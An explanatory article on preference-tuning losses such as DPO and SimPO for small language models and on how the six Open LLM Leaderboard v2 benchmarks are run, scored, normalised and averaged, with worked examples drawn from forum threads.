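# The Open LLM Leaderboard v2 as a test of preference-tuned small models

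## What is preference tuning, and why are small models scored on this leaderboard?

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and comes to favour the better kind. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for it and usually try new ones on small models, meaning here those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). To show a method's effect, many report scores on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran from June 2024 to March 2025. The tests cover instruction following, reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge. None of them uses judgements about which of two answers is better, so it is not obvious how a higher score relates to preferences.

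### From a pretrained model to a preference pair

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, and nearly every method described below works by raising or lowering that probability. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model contains a lot of information about language and the world, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with another question. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers.

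SFT cannot mark an answer as acceptable but worse than another. People also often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A preference pair records such a choice as a prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost. Either a person or another model can make the choice.

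The older way to tune a model on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second model, the reward model, to score winning answers higher than losing ones. The language model then writes answers, and developers adjust it to favour those the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. RLHF is effective, but it takes a lot of computation because it uses several models and generates new text throughout training. It is also often unstable.

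### The DPO loss and its relatives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It is now the standard against which authors compare new methods. Like all such training it works by driving down a number, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where}\quad s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

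Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such triples. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, so the fraction in $s(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

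A low $\beta$ permits larger changes to the model, as a small calculation shows. Before training, the two models are identical, so the fraction equals 1 for both answers and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.63, so moving further from the reference can still reduce it a lot. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely, provided the losing one drops faster.

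The formula follows from the assumptions of RLHF. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two items, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is an unknown reward. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known result that the best possible model under the drift penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term and leaves the expression inside the formula's $\sigma$, so the language model's own probabilities replace the reward model.

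Later methods mostly change one part of this formula. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compare nine losses in *SimPO*, and four of these, besides DPO, come up often. IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error, so that training aims for a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) drops the reference model and combines SFT on the winning answer with a term that raises its odds relative to the loser's. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, uses the average log probability per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage, and requires the winner to lead by a set margin.

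### The usual study

Meng and colleagues ran experiments whose pattern many later papers follow. They gave two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, a round of SFT on a public set of conversations. Each resulting model was the starting checkpoint for all the compared methods. They then trained one copy of it with each loss on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset used throughout this literature, and reported the scores in a table with a row for each method. In a second version of the experiment, they started from chat models that the developers had already tuned. The starting checkpoint wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model, rather than a person, chose the best and the worst to make a pair.

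Small models suit this design because it requires many training runs. A study of nine losses on two models, each in two versions, needs at least 36 tuned models, not counting any extra runs to find good settings.

Each column of the table is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for scoring a model's answers. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so another language model, called the judge, usually marks the answers, either by picking the better of two or by giving a grade. In AlpacaEval 2, for example, GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 questions with the tested model's answers. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

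A model's score depends partly on chance during training. A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and a different seed gives a slightly different model from the same method and data. Many papers train only once per method, but *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports averages over four seeds. On IFEval, the leaderboard's instruction-following test, DPO scored 54.9% and ORPO 54.3%, a gap no larger than the standard deviation across seeds for either method (0.7 percentage points for DPO and 0.6 for ORPO).

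In most of these papers the main claim rests on the judged benchmarks. Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and put the leaderboard tasks in an appendix. Two years later *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes another DPO variant, uses the leaderboard's older tasks to check whether tuning "preserves general task capabilities". On one of its two model families DPO averages 65.67% and the new method 65.50%, which the paper treats as a sign that those capabilities were preserved. This is a modest use of the scores, but readers can also take the same table as a ranking of methods and see a gap of a point or two as an achievement.

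### Hugging Face's leaderboard, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, the RLHF team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, wanted to reproduce and compare the results of several published models. The team found this nearly impossible because developers gave scores without the code behind them and often chose prompts and settings that favored their model. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the team responded by running every model itself in exactly the same setup, with the same questions in the same order. The first version of the leaderboard used six benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). More than two million people visited it in ten months.

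By June 2024 the Hugging Face team had evaluated more than 7,000 models and no longer trusted the leaderboard's tests. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that launched version 2, gives three reasons. The first was saturation, meaning that the tests had become too easy to separate models. The best models were reaching human level on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. The second was contamination, meaning that models had trained on the test questions or on close copies of them. Some of the datasets people used for fine-tuning contained GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions, so this reason bears most directly on tuned models. The third was errors in the tests. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K setup treated a colon as the end of a model's output, so some capable but wordy models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero.

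The replacement benchmarks were IFEval, BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. Hugging Face wanted harder and cleaner questions, and it chose IFEval and BBH partly because their results correlate with human preference. It still tested every model with the same version of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program from the research group EleutherAI that puts benchmark questions to a model and marks the answers. The best model at launch, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged only 43 on a scale where random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, even though it had about nine times as many parameters as the largest models in a typical tuning study.

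Version 2 lasted nine months. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, with results for 4,576 models. The maintainers said they closed it because models had moved on to longer reasoning and acting as agents, which its six tests do not measure. In their closing notice, quoted in Future AGI's *LLM Leaderboard Explained in 2026*, they also worried that the ranking "could encourage people to hill climb irrelevant directions in the field". Hugging Face has not built a third version. Its current scheme, announced in *Community Evals* (2026), lets each benchmark host its own ranking and collects scores from model owners and other users.

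### Why papers still report the six tasks

The tests remain in use partly because the software that runs them is still in use. PyPI's *lm eval*, the download page of the EleutherAI harness, has listed the six as a ready-made group of tasks since July 2024, and Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* gives a single command that runs them all. Scoring requires no paid judge or recruited panel. Researchers also keep the tests out of habit. *LSC-DPO* justifies its choice of tasks by pointing to SimPO and another earlier paper, and an author who wants to compare a new method with older ones has good reason to use the same tests. The wider field has not dropped them either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included the leaderboard in its survey of evaluations after updates had ceased, because so many people had cited it. Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark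 Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, used IFEval, GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores from another public leaderboard to rank 66 models.

The leaderboard's closure ended the common setup. Researchers publishing in 2026 measure scores themselves, on their own hardware and with their own choice of options. Hugging Face warned that even the number of questions processed at once can shift results slightly. Rows within one table are still comparable if the researchers treated every method alike, but comparing them with the archived ranking or another paper's table is much less safe.

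Several of these tests have little left to measure in the strongest models. On IFEval, *PrefPO* (2026) cites scores of 81.3% for GPT-4o, 87.2% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's best model. To get a usable test, *PrefPO* kept only the 148 of 541 prompts that GPT-4o failed at least once in twenty tries. It also used only nine BBH tasks, chosen because GPT-4o scored far below stronger models or because existing prompts had not already brought scores near the top. The other tests are of types that are also becoming less useful for comparing leading models. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) looked at 52 benchmarks across three families of leading models and found that at least one family had passed 80% on 27 of them, most often in mathematics, general knowledge and logical or common-sense reasoning.

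The small models in tuning studies still have room to improve. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, a single base model scored 52.7% on IFEval before tuning and between 52.3% and 57.3% after it, depending on the method. Small models also trail the leading ones on the older, easier tests. By early 2026 leading models scored above 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, according to Hugging Face. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reported 63.4% on MMLU and 52.5% on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B after DPO, and 57.6% and 30.5% for Mistral-7B. MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems replaced those two tests because they are harder, so models like these should have even more room to improve on them. How much room is left depends on the starting checkpoint, though. Of the two model families in *LSC-DPO*, one reaches 55% on GSM8K after DPO and the other 84%.

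## What does each of the six benchmarks ask, and how is it marked?

In IFEval and MATH Level 5, the model writes an answer and a program marks the text. In BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro, the harness (the program that runs the tests) computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, so the model doesn't write anything. Preference tuning aims to change what a model writes, so these four benchmarks can measure its effects only indirectly.

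| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Questions | Options | Chance level | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Follow instructions about the form of an answer | 541 | none | about 0% | generative |
| MATH Level 5 | Solve hard competition problems | 1,324 | none | about 0% | generative |
| BBH | Solve short puzzles about logic, language and general knowledge | 5,761 | 2 to 19 | 29% on average | likelihood |
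| GPQA | Answer expert questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 1,192, with repeats | 4 | 25% | likelihood |
| MuSR | Draw conclusions from a long story | 756 | 2 to 5 | 20% to 50%, depending on the subtask | likelihood |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer academic and professional questions in 14 subjects | 12,032 | 3 to 10 | 10% to 14% | likelihood |

The question counts and scoring types come from the settings that the harness saves with each set of results. In July 2024, a developer posted one of these files on Hugging Face for llama-3-8b-infinistruct-v1 (Infinistruct for short), an 8-billion-parameter model. The file lists IFEval and MATH as tasks in which the model generates text and the other four as multiple choice. *Leaderboard evaluations*, the EleutherAI description that comes with the harness, classifies them the same way. Infinistruct wrote answers to 1,865 of the 21,606 questions, or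 about 9%. The run took 6.6 hours on two consumer graphics cards, so even a small research group can repeat it for every method it compares.

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets the chance level at zero for the two tests with written answers because random text is very unlikely to be right. For the other four, the chance level depends on the number of answer options.

### IFEval: instructions that a program can check

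*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model follows instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum length or a keyword that has to appear a set number of times. This avoids relying on human markers, who are slow and expensive, or on a language model as judge, which may be biased. Zhou, Lu and colleagues, at Google and Yale University, identified 25 types of such instructions and wrote about 500 prompts, each with at least one of them. The leaderboard's version has 541 prompts containing 834 instructions.

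The harness gives the model each prompt with no worked examples and lets it write up to 1,280 tokens. It reports four scores, which are strict and loose versions of two measures. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of all individual instructions it followed. *GAPO* (2025) explains that strict marking requires exact compliance, while loose marking tolerates common variations in the answer.

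Suppose a prompt asks for more than 400 words and at least three mentions of AI, and a model writes 450 words but mentions AI only twice. The model gets zero at the prompt level and one out of two at the instruction level.

The same Infinistruct answers to IFEval had an accuracy of 38.1% at the strict prompt level, 47.3% at the loose prompt level, 52.4% at the strict instruction level and 59.7% at the loose instruction level. These gaps are far larger than the point or two that often separates tuning methods, so an IFEval figure means little unless the paper specifies which score it is.

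The leaderboard also combined the two strict scores into a single figure, but Hugging Face's documentation did not explain how. Two users worked out the method in *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. The pretrained model Llama-2-7B had strict scores of 18.48% for prompts and 31.89% for instructions, and the leaderboard gave their average, 25.19. By the same rule, Infinistruct would get 45.2.

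The Llama-2-7B result also shows that a chance level of zero is a simplification. The model had no instruction tuning, yet it satisfied almost a third of the instructions, which suggests that a model can meet some of them by accident.

IFEval is the closest of the six tests to the usual purpose of preference tuning, because it marks what a model writes in response to a request. But the marking program checks only the form of the response, not whether it is true, relevant or well written. If a prompt asks for more than 400 words and at least three mentions of AI, 401 words of nonsense that mention AI three times would pass. Hugging Face noted when it launched the leaderboard that the format favours chat models and other instruction-tuned models over pretrained ones. It is unclear whether a gain on IFEval's 25 instruction types carries over to other kinds of instruction.

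### MATH Level 5: only the final answer counts

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, each with a full step-by-step solution. According to Hugging Face's *About*, the leaderboard's description page, the problems are at high-school level and come from several sources. The leaderboard uses only the 1,324 test problems at the highest difficulty, level 5: 307 in algebra, 280 in intermediate algebra, 193 in prealgebra, 154 in number theory, 135 in precalculus, 132 in geometry, and 123 in counting and probability.

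Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives a typical problem. It defines an operation # on numbers by three rules:

$$r \,\#\, 0 = r, \qquad r \,\#\, s = s \,\#\, r, \qquad (r+1) \,\#\, s = (r \,\#\, s) + s + 1$$

The task is to find 11 # 5. The first two rules give 0 # 5 = 5. By the third rule, the result grows by 6 each time the first number rises by one. Eleven such steps add 66, so the answer is 71. The calculation is easy once one sees how to chain the rules together, which is the main skill the test requires.

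Before each problem, the prompt shows four example problems with full solutions. (Hugging Face's post says five, but the number is four in both the saved settings and EleutherAI's description.) The model can then write up to 1,024 tokens, which makes MATH the only reasoning test on the leaderboard in which a model can work through intermediate steps before answering.

A program then extracts the final answer and uses algebra software to compare it with the correct one, so that different ways of writing the same expression can count as equal. It marks only the final answer, so a model can get full credit despite faulty reasoning, or no credit because of one slip at the end of a sound argument. The score also depends on whether the program can find the answer in the text. Hugging Face replaced the program in February 2025 because it had rejected many correct answers.

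This test can be very hard for small models. Infinistruct solved 109 of the 1,324 problems, or 8.2%, under the earlier marking. It did best in prealgebra, with 17%, and worst in intermediate algebra, where it solved 5 of 280 problems. A gain of one percentage point on the whole test is about 13 more problems solved.

### How likelihood scoring works

For a multiple-choice question, the harness gives the model the question followed by each option in turn, as if the option were the model's answer. For each option, it multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens, then uses the results to choose one option. The answer is marked correct if the chosen option is the right one.

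The harness uses logarithms of probabilities because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying very small numbers. These logarithms are negative or zero, and the closer one is to zero, the more probable the text.

In *Wrong results or am i understanding something wrong?*, leaderboard user nicobuko posted the stored values for a MuSR question. Mistral-7B-v0.3, a pretrained model of a size common in tuning studies, had to say where a character called Amy would look for a laptop. The correct answer was Steve's desk.

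| Option | Log probability | Probability | Characters | Log probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's bag | −4.74 | 0.87% | 9 | −0.53 |
| Steve's desk | −5.45 | 0.43% | 12 | −0.45 |
| meeting room | −8.60 | 0.02% | 12 | −0.72 |
| storage room | −7.26 | 0.07% | 12 | −0.61 |

The model gave Amy's bag twice the probability of the correct answer, Steve's desk, but the harness still marked the question as correct because it adjusts for length. Each additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number no greater than 1, so long options tend to be less probable than short ones regardless of content. To compensate, the harness divides each option's log probability by the option's length and selects the one with the value closest to zero, which here is Steve's desk. A member of the leaderboard team, replying to nicobuko, recalled that the length was the number of tokens,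 but dividing by the number of characters reproduces the recorded mark.

BBH, GPQA and MuSR use what the harness calls normalised accuracy, which adjusts for the length of each answer option. MMLU-Pro uses plain accuracy, without this adjustment. Normalised accuracy is unrelated to the leaderboard's normalised scores, which adjust for random guessing. The length adjustment matters only where the options differ in length. It has no effect in GPQA and in 17 of the 24 BBH subtasks, because the harness compares letters in brackets, such as (A) and (B). It can change the result in MuSR, where the options are names, places and other phrases, and in BBH subtasks with answers such as "valid" and "invalid".

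The adjustment can also overcorrect. nicobuko posted a second example, a murder mystery in which Llama-3-70B-Instruct had to choose between two suspects, Mackenzie and Ana. The model gave Ana 1.75 times the probability of Mackenzie, but Mackenzie has nine letters and Ana three, so Mackenzie won after the division by length. To win, Ana would have needed to be more than 100,000 times as probable as it was. Mackenzie was the murderer, so the model got the mark.

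### Why four of the six tests ignore what a model writes

In these tests, the harness inserts each option immediately after the prompt, so a model can't write out reasoning steps first, even if they could lead it to the right answer. The harness also ignores everything else the model might have written. In the laptop question, the four options had a combined probability of only 1.4%, so if Mistral-7B had answered freely, it would nearly always have begun with something else, perhaps the number of an option or a full sentence.

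Preference tuning mainly affects what the harness does not score. If it makes a model's answers clearer, more polite or more thorough, those improvements do not count towards the score on these four tests.

Tuning can still change their scores, because it alters the model's probabilities in general, but a change need not mean that the model knows more or reasons better. Suppose tuning made Mistral-7B more inclined to answer with a bare option, so that the log probability of every option in the laptop question rose by 3. Each option would become about 20 times as probable, so their relative probabilities would stay the same, and Amy's bag would still be twice as probable as Steve's desk. After the division by length, though, Amy's bag would score higher, at −0.19 against −0.20 for Steve's desk, and the mark would switch from right to wrong. A method could also gain a mark by making bare answers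 less probable.

This effect requires options of different lengths, so it cannot occur in GPQA or MMLU-Pro. In those two benchmarks, a change in score does mean that the model's ranking of the letters has changed. But the score reflects only the letter the model favours straight after the prompt, and the model might answer differently after writing a paragraph of explanation.

The two tests with written answers assess more than the other four, but neither assesses an answer as a whole. IFEval checks features such as word counts and keywords, and MATH checks the final result. A preference pair records which of two answers a person preferred overall, and that choice may depend on accuracy, tone, completeness and much else.

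### MuSR: stories of about a thousand words

MuSR stands for Multistep Soft Reasoning. Each question comes with a story of about 1,000 words, and the model must combine facts from different parts of it. In the 250 murder mysteries, it must pick the more likely of two suspects. In the 256 object placement questions, it must work out where a character would look for an object, which may not be where the object is. In the 250 team allocation questions, it must find the best way to assign people to tasks.

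Zayne Sprague and colleagues generated the questions for *MuSR* (2023) instead of writing them by hand. They produced a tree of facts that lead to the answer, then had GPT-4 turn the facts into a story. This method can produce harder questions as models improve, but the model writing the story can leave facts out. When GPT-4 wrote a murder mystery from all the facts at once, the story supported only 62% of them. The researchers added steps for the mysteries and the object placement stories, such as writing them in chapters, to get usable questions.

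The researchers tested models in three ways: with a direct question, with a request to reason in writing before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), and with an extended form of that request. The leaderboard doesn't ask for written reasoning. Its prompt contains the story, the question and a numbered list of options, with no worked examples. The harness compares the texts of the options, not their numbers, so a model inclined to answer "2" gets no credit for that even when option 2 is correct.

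Hugging Face reported at the launch that few models did better than random guessing. The best results came from models that could take in 10,000 tokens or more at once, and Hugging Face took this as a sign that the test measures reasoning over long texts. Infinistruct's results fit the first of these observations:

| Subtask | Infinistruct | Chance level that the leaderboard assumes |
|---|---|---|
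| Murder mysteries | 54.0% | 50% |
| Object placement | 30.9% | 20% |
| Team allocation | 30.4% | 33% |

Only the object placement score is far above the assumed chance level, and that level is too low. The leaderboard assumes five options for every question in this subtask. In *Normalization for MuSR object placement*, recojt pointed out that the number ranges from two to five, and the leaderboard team confirmed that it had assumed five throughout. The laptop question, for example, has four options. If that were typical, random guessing would earn 25%, and Infinistruct's lead over chance would shrink from 11 percentage points to 6. If three were typical, guessing would earn 33%, which is more than the model scored.

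### BBH: 24 short puzzles

BBH, or BIG-Bench Hard, is a selection from a much larger collection of tasks called BIG-Bench. Its compilers chose tasks on which language models had not yet outperformed people. The tasks have little in common with each other. Some are pure logic:

- **Boolean expressions:** decide whether an expression such as "not ( ( not not True ) )" is true or false.
- **Web of lies:** decide whether the last person in a chain tells the truth, given what each person says about the one before.
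- **Object tracking:** follow a series of swaps between people and say who ends up with which object.

Other subtasks depend on language or general knowledge. In one, the model has to identify the sarcastic sentence in a pair, and in another it has to choose the funniest change to the name of a film or band, such as "counting cows" for the band Counting Crows. Other questions cover the order of adjectives, errors in translations from German, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible ("Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is not, because Cazorla plays soccer). In one subtask, the model has to say how a typical person would judge whether someone acted intentionally.

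Hugging Face describes BBH as a set of 23 tasks but lists 24 subtasks, and the harness runs all 24. Object tracking and logical deduction each appear in versions with three, five and seven objects, so the list covers 20 kinds of task. Hugging Face also mentions multistep arithmetic in its description, but the list doesn't include it. The nearest subtask is object counting, where the model counts the fruits or vegetables in a list. Most subtasks have 250 questions, and the smallest, about a table of penguins, has 146.

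Each prompt begins with three examples, which show a question and its correct option without explanation. The chance level ranges from 50% on the eight subtasks with two options to about 5% on object counting, where the harness compares every number from 0 to 18. The chance level averages 29% over the subtasks, and Infinistruct scored 50.4% overall.

That overall score combines very different results. Infinistruct got 77.6% on Boolean expressions and 73.6% on the sports sentences, where chance is 50%. On object tracking, it got 34.4% with three objects (chance is 33.3%), 18.4% with five (20.0%) and 15.2% with seven (14.3%). A person would usually solve these puzzles by noting who holds what after every swap. A model can't do this under likelihood scoring, which may explain why Infinistruct scored near chance, although results from a single model can't establish the cause.

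Some of the material is also faulty. In the subtask on film recommendations, the model has to choose a film similar to four others. Two of the three worked examples split one title into two consecutive options, "They Shoot Horses" and "Don't They". The same three examples precede all 250 questions, so every prompt in the subtask contains the error. In the questions about coloured objects, two of the three worked examples include a "scrunchiephone charger", apparently two objects run together.

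The harness compares the same set of letters for every question in a subtask, even if a question has fewer options. For film recommendations it always compares six letters, from (A) to (F), but one of the worked examples has only four options. A model can therefore lose a mark by favouring a letter that isn't among the question's options. Tuning could improve the score a little just by making the model better at keeping to the options listed.

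### GPQA: expert questions that count more than once

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge of biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions to be answerable by experts but very hard for everyone else. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its page *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* that experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with access to the web.

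The authors restrict access to the dataset and ask others not to publish questions from it, so that developers do not train on them by accident. The following question is invented and easier than the real ones:

*A chemist treats (R)-2-bromobutane with sodium azide in a polar aprotic solvent and reduces the product with lithium aluminium hydride. What is the main product?*

*(A) (R)-butan-2-amine (B) (S)-butan-2-amine (C) an equal mixture of both (D) but-2-ene*

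The answer is (B). The azide attacks the molecule from the side opposite the bromine, which turns the molecule's arrangement into its mirror image, and the reduction leaves that arrangement unchanged. Answering requires knowing both reactions and applying them in the right order, so searching for the starting material's name would not be enough.

The prompt contains the question and four lettered options, with no worked examples. As in the other likelihood tests, the model must assign the highest probability to the right letter without writing out any reasoning first. Infinistruct answered 32.9% of the questions correctly, about 8 percentage points above chance.

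For GPQA, the harness pools the results from three overlapping sets of questions, called Diamond (198 questions), main (448) and extended (546), so the test has fewer different questions than the total of 1,192. Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as the 198 most challenging questions from GPQA, so these count at least twice. If the extended set also contains the whole main set, as its name implies, there are only 546 different questions, of which 198 count three times, 250 twice and 98 once. The hardest questions then have the most influence on the score, and changing the answer to one of them can change the score by three marks.

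The harness shuffles the four options separately for each set, so a repeated question can appear with its options in a different order. A model whose answer changes with the order may get the question right in one set and wrong in another.

There is also some doubt about the answers. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports an estimated objectivity of 74%, based on expert assessment. If that is right, experts could dispute the answers to up to about a quarter of the questions. However, strong models now score well above 74%. Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 96.3% on Diamond, by GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a very capable model reaches nearly all the marked answers, at least in this set. That score isn't directly comparable with one from the leaderboard's version of the test, because the models in that ranking write text before the company marks their answers.

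### MMLU-Pro: the largest test, without the reasoning it was built for

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, more than the other five tests combined. It covers 14 subjects, including mathematics, physics, law, engineering, psychology and health. Yubo Wang and colleagues introduced it in *MMLU-Pro* (2024) and built it from MMLU, which the first version of the leaderboard used. They removed trivial and faulty questions, added college-level exam problems and raised the number of options from four to ten.

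These changes made it easier to tell strong models apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1 percentage point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Having more options helps because a model that doesn't know the answer is less likely to guess correctly.

About 17% of MMLU-Pro's questions have between three and nine options instead of ten, as ekurtic noticed in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* and the leaderboard team confirmed. Random guessing would therefore score between 10.2%, if all of those questions had nine options, and 14.0%, if they all had three, but the leaderboard assumes 10%. Infinistruct scored 34.0%, so we can still conclude that it wasn't only guessing. The difference matters more for weaker models.

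The prompt starts with five examples, each with a question, its options and the letter of the correct answer. The model then gets a new question, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. This departs greatly from the test's original purpose. Wang and colleagues wanted questions that require deliberate reasoning, and found that models need to write out their reasoning to do well. Writing it out brought no such benefit on the original MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge.

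The leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro leaves out that written reasoning. It can still show whether a model recognises the right answer, but a tuning method that improved the model's written reasoning might raise its score on the original MMLU-Pro without changing its leaderboard score. Papers can report either version under the same name, and a model's score on one is a poor guide to its score on the other.

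## How are the six scores combined, and what happens near chance level?

The leaderboard's average is the unweighted mean of six normalised scores. Normalising subtracts the score expected from random guessing and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100. A typical small model's normalised scores on GPQA, MuSR and often MATH are close to 0, so most of its average comes from the other three tests.

### The formula and where it applies

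Hugging Face converts a raw score $r$ on a test with chance level $c$ like this:

$$\text{normalised score} = \begin{cases} 100 \times \dfrac{r-c}{1-c} & \text{if } r \ge c \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } r < c \end{cases}$$

For multiple-choice questions, $c$ is 1 divided by the number of options. For IFEval and MATH, $c$ is 0, so the formula only turns a share into a percentage. Chance on GPQA is 25%, so a model that gets 60% is 35 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 75, and its normalised score is 46.7.

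The normalised score estimates the percentage of questions to which a model knows the answer, assuming it guesses the rest at random. If it knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions, its raw score will be about $k + (1-k)c$, which the formula converts to $100k$. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, because they can rule out some options without knowing the answer. They can also favour a tempting wrong option, which is one way to score below chance.

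For BBH and MuSR, Hugging Face applies the formula to each subtask, sets negative results to 0, and then averages the subtasks with equal weight. This means you can't calculate the normalised score from the overall raw score alone. In *Raw results to normalized results*, the user Ilyasch2 tried several ways to do so for MuSR, without success, before the leaderboard team explained the extra step.

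Hugging Face applies the formula once to the whole of GPQA and once to the whole of MATH, rather than treating GPQA's three question sets or MATH's seven subjects as subtasks. The user who started the thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores* did treat them as subtasks, and got 1.84 on GPQA and 1.33 on MATH for Llama-2-7B. The published scores were 2.24 and 1.21, which match pooled counts of 318 right answers out of 1,192 and 16 out of 1,324. The same user took the chance level on MMLU-Pro to be 0 and got 18.61, almost double the published 9.57.

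The harness outputs raw scores. When chenxiaobooo asked about this in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?*, the leaderboard team replied that it normalises scores only for display on the leaderboard. Researchers who run the harness themselves may or may not normalise their scores before publishing. The GPQA column usually shows which kind a paper reports, because a small model's raw GPQA score is normally between 25 and 35, while its normalised score is about 10 or less.

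### From six raw scores to one average

Llama-3-Instruct-8B-DPO is one of the models that Meng and colleagues tuned for their comparison of losses. Hugging Face's results table gives these scores for it, with MATH marked by the program in use before February 2025:

| Benchmark | Raw score | Chance level | Calculation | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.57% | 0% | none needed | 67.57 |
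| BBH | 49.91% | 29% on average | mean of 24 subtasks | 28.51 |
| MATH Level 5 | 3.47% | 0% | none needed | 3.47 |
| GPQA | 27.18% | 25% | 100 × 2.18 / 75 | 2.91 |
| MuSR | 37.38% | 34% on average | mean of 3 subtasks | 3.93 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.65% | 10% | 100 × 26.65 / 90 | 29.61 |
| **Average** | **37.03%** | | | **22.67** |

The table doesn't include subtask results, but only one set of correct-answer counts for MuSR fits both the raw and the normalised score. The model solved 127 of 250 murder mysteries (50.8%), 70 of 256 object placement questions (27.3%) and 85 of 250 team allocation questions (34.0%). With chance levels of 50%, 20% and 33.3%, the normalised subtask scores are 1.6, 9.2 and 1.0, and their mean is 3.93. Applying the formula to the overall raw score would give 4.48.

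For the same answers, the raw average is more than 14 points higher than the normalised one. One paper's raw average therefore can't be compared with another's normalised average, even if both used identical settings.

### What a percentage point is worth

Above chance level, normalising multiplies every raw difference by $1/(1-c)$, which is larger for questions with fewer options. One percentage point becomes 1.11 points on MMLU-Pro, 1.33 on GPQA and 2 on the murder mysteries, which have only two options. Based on the numbers of options that Hugging Face lists for the subtasks, a gain of one percentage point on every subtask raises the overall score by 1.50 points on BBH and 1.58 on MuSR.

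Each benchmark then counts for a sixth of the average:

| Benchmark | Normalised points per percentage point | Effect of that gain on the average | Effect of one more right answer on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.025, for a prompt with one instruction |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.0015 |
| GPQA | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.019 |
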